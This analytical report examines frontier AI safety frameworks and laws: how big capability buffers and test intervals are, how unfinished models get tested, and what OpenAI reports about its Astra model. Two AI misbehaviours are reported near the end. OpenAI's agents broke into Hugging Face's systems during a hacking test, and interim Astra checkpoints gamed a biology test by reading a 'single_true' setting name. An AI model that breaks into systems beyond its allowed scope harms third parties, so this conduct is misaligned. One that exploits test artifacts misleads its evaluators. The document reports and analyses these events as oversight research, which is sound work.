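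To account for missed ability, Anthropic promised to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them, and expected this and the buffer together to reduce the risk of passing the threshold during training. It also thought it might later need to give checkpoints the full fine-tuning. The worst case is uncommon. If the model passes the trigger level midway between two tests, in multiplicative terms, it grows by only a factor of 2 before the next one. A 6x buffer then leaves a factor of 3 for missed ability, which is still less than 5.

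Whether a factor of 1.5 is enough for growth during the test depends on how long the run has lasted when the test begins. At a constant speed, total compute is proportional to elapsed time, so it grows by a factor of 1.5 when the elapsed time does. A test that begins on day 12 must therefore finish by day 18, while one that begins on day 40 can last until day 60. A two-week test that began on day 12 would let compute grow by a factor of 2.2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed about a month for testing and the decision that follows, which fits within a factor of 1.5 only if the run has already lasted two months. Ability can also grow faster than compute, for example when the learning rate falls near the end of a run. A developer can avoid growth during the test by pausing the run, which makes d equal to 1.

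Skipping the fine-tuning would make the buffer impractically large. If instruction tuning and reasoning training together multiply effective compute by very roughly 100, the buffer would have to be 4 × 1.5 × 100 = 600. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of frontier models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for larger training runs, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informal estimate of 3 for post-training. At that rate, models would reach the trigger for a 600x buffer about 22 months before they reached the threshold.

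### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the three factors multiply, so a test that misses a factor of 5 today will still miss a factor of 5 when the model is stronger. If reinforcement learning adds more to stronger frontier checkpoints, as it did in the smaller models that Chang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues tested, m grows during the run. The developer should then use its estimate of m for a model near the threshold. If stacked improvements have diminishing returns, however, multiplying separate estimates of post-training gains would make m too large.

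Using a single buffer assumes that one scale of effective compute fits every dangerous ability. Gains from post-training differ by task, so a developer may need a different buffer for each ability.

The rule leaves out sampling noise, which a developer can include as a fourth factor. If a model solves 20 of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points on that test, a score that is 4 points too low is equivalent to underestimating effective compute by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. If the tenfold increase adds 30 points, the factor is only about 1.4.

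The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the developer knows how much effective compute separates the trigger from the threshold. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic's buffer was a pass mark. A model would set off the trigger if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and it passed a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeded on 7% of its tries at every task would pass about half of them, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is 52%, so the trigger would go off long before the model was reliable. But nobody knew whether such a model was 6x or 60x below the threshold in effective compute, because nobody had a model above the threshold to compare it with.

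### How other developers set intervals and buffers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred, but it gave no figure for a buffer. Under the same assumptions, a 2x interval needs a buffer of 2 × 1.5 × 5 = 15, half of what Anthropic's 4x interval needs. However, the shorter interval does not reduce the amount of ability that each test misses.

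OpenAI also planned to act on forecasts. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique, and new estimates suggest that a model in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The company then stops training the model until it has sufficient safeguards. An accurate forecast can replace a buffer, but forecasts tend to be too low when post-training methods change, and in this scenario the company happens to discover the technique before the model finishes training.

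Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, set a goal of testing models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company planned to design tests that a model would pass before it came within 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of the threshold. The minimum buffer therefore equalled the interval between tests. If a model first passed the tests at that minimum distance, the buffer left no extra margin for capability gains during testing or for abilities the tests had missed.

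A model could grow by more than the buffer between two tests, because compute and fine-tuning methods can improve at the same time. At Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year, three months of post-training progress is worth a factor of about 1.3. With a nearly sixfold increase in compute as well, a model could have grown by a factor of nearly 7.9 just before the next test. Google DeepMind counted abilities from foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding as part of a model's capabilities, but its tests still have to elicit them. The critical post *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* also pointed out that the intervals were an aim, not a commitment.

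By February 2025, Google DeepMind had dropped the numbers and said it would test its most powerful models "regularly" (Google DeepMind, 2025). It introduced an "alert threshold", a test result indicating that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps alert thresholds and still gives no figure for the buffer. The company may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is too fast for the buffer. This is sensible, since a fixed multiple can become too small when progress speeds up. But the definition of an alert threshold covers only growth between tests, so the company has to account for the other two factors separately.

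In 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* referred to "appropriate safety margins", also without a number. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This works like a buffer whose size depends on the quality of the tests. If the company can only estimate a model's ability to within a factor of 10, it has to act when the model tests 10x below the threshold. If better tests narrow the uncertainty to a factor of 3, it can wait until the model is 3x below, so it has a reason to improve its tests. But a developer that overrates its own elicitation will rule out too much. OpenAI partly guards against this by treating a one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound. The practice also does not limit how much a model's ability can grow between tests, since OpenAI runs its main suite of tests before deployment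 and not at set points in training.

| Framework | When to test | Buffer | Left after growth between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | every 4x in effective compute; every 3 months | 6x | 1.5x |
| OpenAI, 2023 | every 2x; major algorithmic breakthroughs | no number | – |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | every 6x; every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (aims) | at least 6x, or 3 months | possibly nothing |
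| Anthropic, 2025 | every 4x; every 6 months of post-training progress | no number | – |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | no fixed interval | "safety buffer", no number | – |
| OpenAI, 2026 | before deployment | "safety margins", no number | – |

### Why Anthropic removed its numbers

When Anthropic adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) on October 15, 2024, it dropped the 6x buffer and its 1% limit on post-training. It kept the 4x interval but lengthened the time-based interval from three months to six.

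The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives three reasons for replacing the two figures. Testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and over improving their methods. Specific rules such as the 1% limit could become outdated as research advanced. The company also considered the science of evaluations too immature for "confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require. It instead asked testers to match the effort of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results.

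The staffing argument is reasonable. A thorough test that lowers m from 5 to 2 reduces the required buffer by a factor of 2.5, while going from three months of post-training progress to six, at 3x a year, raises growth between tests by a factor of only 1.3. But the longer interval would have been too long for the old buffer of 6. Six months of post-training progress at that rate is a factor of about 1.73, so a model could grow by a factor of almost 4 × 1.73, or 6.9, between tests, even before any growth during the test.

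The argument that the science is immature is weaker. Uncertainty about the right buffer is a reason to publish a range or choose a cautious figure, and Anthropic could have kept 6x as a minimum. In 2023, it had expected to become stricter at higher levels of risk, either by testing at every 2x or by using a more conservative buffer to allow for progress in post-training.

The revised policy kept a margin, but expressed it as a judgement. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training methods. If it could not, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold. When a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

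The buffer rule can supply a figure for that limit. If a developer estimates that a model's tested ability is a factor of D below the threshold, the next test should begin before effective compute has grown by

i = D / (d × m)

For example, if D is 12, growth during the test is a factor of 1.5, and the test misses a factor of 5, the next test is due after growth by a factor of 12/(1.5 × 5), or 1.6. If this number is below 1, the developer should not continue training without stronger safeguards.

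Critics accepted some of the changes. *Anthropic: announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called six months fine for now. But it argued that once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster, a developer should test the final model before deployment instead of relying on a test from the past six months. It acknowledged that testing the final model costs money, delays the release and gives companies a reason to rush. A critic quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, and wanted a firm commitment to one at least every six months.

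In that discussion, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team also responded to doubts about the company's statement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The employee said that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that even better elicitation was unlikely to show them crossing. This reasoning applies the buffer rule informally. Missing a factor of 5 matters little if a model is 100x below the threshold, but the argument fails at 10x below, because missed ability and growth during the test together take up a factor of 7.5, leaving room for only 1.3x growth before the next test.

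Anthropic's current policy no longer sets a buffer or a test interval based on effective compute. The company commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with separate analyses in between for some significantly more capable or riskier models. At a growth rate of 35x a year, effective compute increases about 6x in six months, as much as the entire old buffer.

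### False alarms

A wider buffer causes more false alarms, in which a model sets off the trigger but never becomes dangerous. Suppose each of a developer's finished models has ten times the effective compute of the one before. With a 6x buffer, at most one model will set off the trigger without reaching the threshold. With a 30x buffer, one or two will. If effective compute grows 35x a year, the trigger will also go off about 11 months before the threshold instead of about 6. If each alarm stops training for months, the developer loses a lot of time to safeguards it does not yet need, and its staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

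Testing in stages can make an alarm less disruptive. Anthropic proposed that a high score on a simple multiple-choice test would lead to a more thorough test. If a model set off the trigger before the necessary safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too conservative. If the model was well below the threshold, the company would write new tests, update its policy and continue training. A company can then use the wide buffer to decide when to investigate, and a narrower one, based on a better test, to decide when to add safeguards.

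The developer can also reduce the factors that make a wide buffer necessary:

| Procedure | Growth between tests | Growth during a test | Missed ability | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 4x, with light fine-tuning | 4 | 1.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Test every 2x instead | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Also pause training during tests | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Also improve the fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

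These figures are invented, apart from the intervals and the 1.5, but the trade-off is real. A developer that finds false alarms too expensive can spend more on testing. Moving the trigger closer to the threshold also saves money, but it increases the risk. Google DeepMind allows itself to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the model is still far from the capability threshold and its risks are acceptable. This is justified when a better test shows that the old one was too cautious. But an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the developer moved the trigger for that reason or because the alarm was inconvenient.

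### Reinforcement learning and effective compute

Effective compute is a poor guide to when a model needs retesting during reinforcement learning. Over months of this training, the model's error in predicting text may hardly change while it becomes much better at hacking. Anthropic's six-month interval for post-training was a reasonable substitute when progress was steady, but a developer that increases its reinforcement learning tenfold can make far more progress in a single run than six months would usually bring.

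One solution is to schedule tests by measured ability. When a post-training run ends, Google DeepMind checks for material changes in capability using general benchmarks and the model's other characteristics. It may also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. This catches improvements from any source. However, a check at the end of a run comes too late to limit capability gains during the run, and a general benchmark may miss a gain in one dangerous skill.

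A developer can also count reinforcement learning compute separately. In the invented example from the discussion of post-training's share of compute, each tenfold increase in post-training compute adds 5 points and each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 10. Doubling post-training compute therefore adds 1.5 points, the same gain as a 1.4x increase in effective compute. The developer could test after every doubling and use 1.4 as its interval in the buffer rule. It would need a different rule for the start of reinforcement learning, when there is no earlier amount to double and the model may improve quickly. The safest simple rule is to test just before this stage and again soon after it begins.

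### Buffers without a number

If a developer says only that its margin is "appropriate", outsiders cannot check whether it is large enough or whether the company has reduced it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, makes the broader complaint that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

Developers can reply that a precise number would imply more certainty than they have, and the history of the 6x buffer supports them. Nobody knew how much effective compute separated the trigger from the threshold, so outsiders could not have checked the buffer, even if Anthropic had published the training and testing records they needed to check its 4x interval. A number can also become a target. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* warns that a company can easily satisfy safety requirements while losing their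 value if it treats them as boxes to tick.

A developer can give a number for the buffer without claiming that it is exact, by publishing a range for each of its estimates. If growth between tests (i) is 4x, growth during a test (d) is 1.2x to 2x, and missed ability (m) is 2x to 10x, the buffer should be between about 10x and 80x. That range is wide, but the estimates would show readers that 6x is too small and that most of the uncertainty comes from missed ability.

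A developer can also check these estimates afterwards. If it keeps an old checkpoint and retests it a year later with better elicitation, the improvement is a lower bound on what the first test missed. Once a model has reached the capability threshold, the developer can roughly estimate how large the buffer was by dividing that model's effective compute by that of the first model that set off the trigger. Both checks come too late for the models concerned, but the developer could use them to set the next buffer with less guesswork.

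## What safety frameworks and laws say about testing unfinished models

An evaluation trigger has no effect during training if the policy behind it applies only to finished models. Most large AI developers have published a frontier safety framework, which is a policy for managing severe risks. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have added rules. Most of these texts focus on released models. What each text means for a model still in training depends on whether it covers the model, what condition the model must be in when the developer tests it, what the developer must do if the test finds a dangerous ability, and who decides.

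### Which models the texts cover

Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with unfinished models most directly. Anthropic committed to testing its models during training and fine-tuning. It also committed to applying stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), if a model was dangerous at any stage of training, for example after pre-training but before it had learned to refuse harmful requests.

Version 2.2 of the policy, from 2025, had no comparable passage. Anthropic promised to "routinely test" new and existing models but did not specify when in training the rule began to apply to a new model. It planned to track effective compute during pre-training, so a model could in principle have needed a full assessment before its training ended.

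In version 3.4, from July 2026, coverage depends on whether anyone is using the model. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover every released model and some that only its staff use. An internal model must be included if the company determines it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research must also be included. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), includes an unreleased system called Model 2. Staff used it heavily for coding and agent work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

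This rule doesn't cover an unfinished model that nobody is using, however capable it is. It also doesn't cover an internal model whose only unusual danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon, because it covers internal models only for misalignment or automated research. This gap matters if someone steals the weights. Anthropic promises security controls for models with that ability, but its policy doesn't require the company to check for it at any particular point during training.

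OpenAI promises in its 2025 Preparedness Framework to test models before deployment and "during development". But according to a later passage, it will select "an appropriate checkpoint during development" to test only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This saves effort on weak models, but if the forecast is too low because post-training has improved, as it was for Llama 3.1, OpenAI will skip the test that could have revealed the mistake. The revision that Constantin reported may change this rule.

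OpenAI wrote a second document, the 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its wording on unfinished models is weaker, since it says that risk assessment "may" take place during development. The processes it describes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight.

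Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework provides for risk management on "various checkpoints" and for a check on capability changes after a post-training run. The framework covers unfinished models, but the company doesn't commit to particular checkpoints.

Microsoft's 2025 framework had a clearer schedule, with benchmark tests during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. Any model that did well was to get deeper tests. Amazon's 2025 framework also called for tests during training, but set no schedule. In its own framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the framework's highest risk level, which implies some testing before the model is finished.

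The 2025 frameworks from xAI and NVIDIA contained less guidance on testing unfinished models. One of xAI's release criteria was that a system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This measures how well a model refuses, which a base model has not yet learned to do, so it would be little use for testing a checkpoint's abilities. NVIDIA planned to restrict access to the weights of any model that showed frontier capabilities before release, but it did not schedule tests during training.

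European law has the broadest coverage. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins when its large pre-training run starts and includes any later training by the same company. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025. Its signatories agree to run light evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout the model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points, which can be dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development, and must justify the choice. The Code requires a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, but not at every trigger point.

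California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers as soon as they start training a model that they intend to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from developing or storing a model, but it doesn't require any tests during training. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how they assess dangerous capabilities, and how they review those assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. For a checkpoint that is only in storage, the law requires the developer to describe how it secures the weights, but not to test what the model can do.

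New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It has no schedule for testing unfinished models either.

### What condition the model must be in

Anthropic's 2023 policy is unusual because it explained why a test during training might give a low result. It said that some stages of fine-tuning, which could be slow or expensive, would not have happened yet, and that performance might not rise in proportion to compute partway through a run. The second reason would cover the effect of a learning rate that is still high.

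The company's main remedy was to fine-tune the model before testing it. It also suggested that it might later adjust the difficulty of the tasks to allow for an unfinished model's limitations. For example, a checkpoint that completes each step of a task 90% of the time will complete only 12% of 20-step tasks but 59% of five-step tasks, so a tester could base the evaluation trigger on the shorter tasks. The tester would still need to know how a checkpoint's success on short tasks relates to a finished model's success on long ones. Fine-tuning has the advantage that it can remove some of the checkpoint's faults.

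By 2025, testers carrying out a full assessment under Anthropic's policy had to give the model at least basic fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to use versions without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting. Of the company policies discussed here, Anthropic's comes closest to a written requirement for light fine-tuning.

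The minimum did not apply to the preliminary check that decided whether a model needed a full assessment. This could have been a serious gap, because a checkpoint might score too low on the preliminary check to get the fine-tuning that would have raised its score. Anthropic partly avoided the problem by measuring effective compute from the performance of pre-trained models. If neither the old nor the new model has had post-training, its absence affects both scores. But that comparison cannot detect improvements in post-training methods, which only the six-month rule covered.

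Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets no minimum for fine-tuning. The company promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that a model is risky, and it must publish the evidence it relied on. Its reports may therefore show how it elicited a model's abilities, but the policy does not specify how it must do so.

OpenAI's 2025 standard is demanding and matches elicitation to the relevant adversary. But the company wrote it for deployment candidates, which have already had most of their post-training, and the framework has no separate procedure for a checkpoint that can't yet follow instructions. The standard, applied literally, would require a lot of fine-tuning for such a checkpoint, because a capable thief could fine-tune a stolen copy. But a tester could also read it as requiring only good prompts and a model that doesn't refuse.

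Microsoft's framework listed fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's full capabilities in deeper tests. Google DeepMind has aimed to test models with suitable scaffolding, but scaffolding helps a checkpoint only if the checkpoint can already use tools. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about benchmarks run before fine-tuning is non-binding guidance for its member companies.

The EU Code's strict rules on elicitation apply to full evaluations but not to the light evaluations at trigger points, which matter most for unfinished models. In a full evaluation, a signatory must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk of underestimating the model and must at least match the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve. The Code lists fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra computation as possible methods. Because light evaluations are exempt, a company could give a base checkpoint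 a multiple-choice exam in a format it hasn't learned, record a score near chance and count that as a light evaluation.

The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since companies would choose very few trigger points if each one required months of elicitation. The Code also requires safety margins that allow for underestimated test results and for capability gains after the assessment. But it doesn't specify the size of these margins, and it lets the company decide whether a weak result from a light test justifies a closer look. Requiring light fine-tuning at the trigger point just before reinforcement learning would add relatively little cost and close much of this gap.

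Neither California nor New York requires a particular kind of elicitation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to describe how they test whether someone could misuse a model after modifying it or running it with more computing power. Later amendments replaced most of that bill with language similar to California's.

### What a developer must do after a dangerous result

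Anthropic's 2023 policy set out what the company would do if a model set off an evaluation trigger. If the next level of security was ready, the company would activate it and continue training. If not, it would pause training while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

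Anthropic also planned for the possibility that its tests had missed a dangerous ability. If a deployed model turned out to be able to pass the dangerous-capability tests, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses were safe.

The 2025 version put more emphasis on temporary safeguards. When a model needed ASL-3 protection that was unavailable, Anthropic could use faster measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If none was good enough, it would delete the weights. Anthropic would also pause pre-training of any model with at least as much effective compute as that model until the stronger security was in place. Training could resume before safeguards for users were ready, because a model in pre-training has no users.

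This pause rule lets a developer act on an unfinished model's score without waiting for the finished model or estimating how much post-training will add. Suppose a company's last model scored 30% on a test before post-training and 60% afterwards, and the finished version needed ASL-3 security. If a checkpoint of the next model also scores 30%, its effective compute is about the same, so the company pauses training. But the rule works only after one model has crossed the threshold, and it triggers too late if better post-training would make the new model dangerous from a starting score of 20%.

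In February 2026, Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. In the current text, Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while competitors continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

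The company now commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither commitment covers a checkpoint that could help make biological weapons but could not automate AI research. Competition is a real problem for a company that pauses alone, but a weaker reason to drop a testing requirement, because a company that tests a checkpoint and continues training at least knows what it needs to protect.

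Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. It has since used that freedom to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. Until it does, outsiders cannot hold the company to a similar delay for a later model.

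OpenAI's 2025 framework still has an explicit rule for stopping development. A model that reaches the High threshold needs suitable security controls during development and protection against misuse before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is a strong response, but the framework's narrow rule on testing checkpoints makes OpenAI less likely to learn early that a model has reached a threshold.

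OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework deals mainly with release. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce that risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for continued development and internal use. The sections on risk assessment and safeguards do not require OpenAI to stop a training run if the risk is unacceptable.

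Other companies' rules also varied. Microsoft's 2025 framework called for a pause in development and deployment if the company found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Meta would stop development at its Critical level, but would only withhold release at the level below. Amazon's main commitment was to withhold deployment until its safeguards were adequate.

Under the EU Code, a signatory may continue developing a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must take measures to reduce them and then assess the model again. A worrying result at a trigger point should first lead to a broader or deeper assessment. California leaves the consequences to each company's own framework.

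### Who decides, and which promises the law can enforce

In 2023, if a test proved too cautious, Anthropic could not resume training until its board had approved the updated policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects board members. If a model had already passed the threshold, the chief executive, the head of information security and others would meet immediately to decide whether to delete its weights.

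The 2025 version gave the main decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They had to inform the board and the trust before deployment. The same two people now approve each risk report and any development plans that depend on it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic also needs approval from the board and the trust if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks.

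At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. Microsoft gave the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, and Google DeepMind gives it to internal governance bodies. At all three companies, the people who decide whether to stop a run work for the company that would bear the cost.

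Regulators have limited power over a training run in progress. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market, but it has no express power to halt training. In California, large developers regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

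SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, which makes the wording of those frameworks more important. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as that document. A statement that assessment "may" happen during development gives California little to enforce. The Critical rule on halting development is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says sometimes goes beyond its legal obligations. Anthropic also handles such legal requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The most specific promises about unfinished models are therefore mostly voluntary.

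The same OpenAI document is also the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. Signatories must describe and justify their trigger points in the full framework, which they give to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's summary lists no trigger points in its sections on risk assessment. European regulators may know when OpenAI tests its unfinished models, but the public can't tell from this summary.

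### The texts compared

"No specific rule" means that the text does not explain how to prepare a checkpoint that lacks post-training.

| Text | Does it cover unfinished models? | Condition when tested | After a dangerous result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | yes, at any stage of training | fine-tuned first | pause unless the next level of security is ready | executives; board approves policy changes |
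| Anthropic, 2025 | partly, by tracking pre-training | basic fine-tuning in full assessments | stronger safeguards; pause comparable runs if security is not ready | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, 2026 | only some models in internal use | no specific rule | publish a risk analysis; delay in two competitive situations | the same two; sometimes also the board and trust |
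| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2025 | if forecasts and threat models justify it | no specific rule | security controls at High; halt development at Critical | leadership, with board oversight |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | assessment "may" take place | no specific rule | no deployment until the risk is acceptable | company, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | yes, "various checkpoints" | no specific rule | further assessment and safeguards | internal governance bodies |
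| Microsoft, 2025 | yes, during and after pre-training | fine-tuning among the methods for deeper tests | pause if the risk cannot be reduced | executive officers or delegates |
| Amazon, 2025 | yes, without a schedule | no specific rule | no deployment until safeguards are adequate | senior leaders |
| Meta, 2025 | by implication | no specific rule | stop development at Critical | senior leaders |
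| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | yes, from the start of pre-training | strict elicitation rules, but not for light tests at trigger points | assess further; continue only if the risk is acceptable | company, supervised by the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | developer covered from the start of training; no tests required during it | no rule | follow the company's own framework | company; attorney general enforces |
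| New York RAISE Act, as amended | similar to California | no rule | follow the company's own framework | company, with state oversight |

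## What developers have reported from tests during training

Developers mostly decide for themselves when to test an unfinished model and what to publish about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described such tests, and outside testers have described a few more. Published reports almost never give the unfinished and finished models' scores on the same test together with an explanation of how the testers prepared each version. Without that information, readers can't tell how far the early test understated what the finished model can do.

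### OpenAI's Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

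OpenAI relied on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It published no scores and did not say which checkpoint it tested. The tests came late in training. They showed large advances in agentic coding, so the model had almost certainly had a lot of post-training already, and OpenAI released it only 27 days later.

OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

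On August 18, OpenAI disclosed two larger interruptions. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. OpenAI explained on September 1 that the larger runs were for future versions of Astra. It had restarted the largest one on August 28.

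A separate security failure probably did more than the capability test to cause the two-week pause. Shortly before the Astra finding, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work step by step.

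Accounts of why OpenAI paused training differ. On August 18, OpenAI cited both the incident and the Astra finding. On September 1, it wrote that it had paused after the incident to strengthen its training systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause to the company's rule on Critical models, and quoted OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The September account fits the dates better. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on August 18, and if two full weeks had passed by then, the pause began by August 4, before the Critical finding. Early test results could still have influenced the decision.

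The stricter controls on Astra itself were more clearly a result of the tests. On August 18, many Astra jobs were still on hold because OpenAI had not moved them to environments that met the new standard.

### The early finding and the final one

By September 1, OpenAI had gone from being unable to rule out the Critical level to a firm finding that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model two days later, gives scores for the finished model and its predecessor:

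| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once (CyScenarioBench) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Exploiting software like that in OpenAI's internal systems (Sandbox Bench) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts (SRE-Bench) | 68.7% | 99.2% |

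OpenAI gives no separate scores for the August version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the finished model did better. The firmer conclusion may come from more training or only from more testing of much the same model. OpenAI attributes it to new evidence and additional evaluations, which suggests testing accounts for at least part of the change.

The most direct evidence came from a test that used a lot of elicitation. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents to share the work. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack, so a test with a 24-hour limit would have recorded a failure. The version of the browser it attacked turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official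 release. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, which ran without public internet access.

The August finding still led to the right classification almost four weeks before release, because OpenAI did not wait for proof.

The system card comes closest to comparing two versions in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave a pre-release checkpoint its virology troubleshooting test, and the checkpoint correctly answered 57.8% of the questions it didn't refuse. In OpenAI's own run, Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with them counted as right, so it refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding those, it scored about 60% (55.8/92.7). The difference of about 2 points is too small to mean much, because a score on 322 questions has a standard error of about 2.7 points and the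 two testers may have used different prompts or tools.

Refusals can distort a comparison much more than this. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% when refusals were counted as wrong and 90% when they were counted as right. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit. OpenAI also ran some biological design tests on a new helpful-only version, which did slightly better than the release version on some and slightly worse on others.

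Interim checkpoints of Astra also exposed a fault in one test. In each task, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some checkpoints inferred this from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found the problem by reading transcripts and is retiring the test. From the scores alone, it could have mistaken this shortcut for skill in biology.

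### Anthropic's tests on several checkpoints

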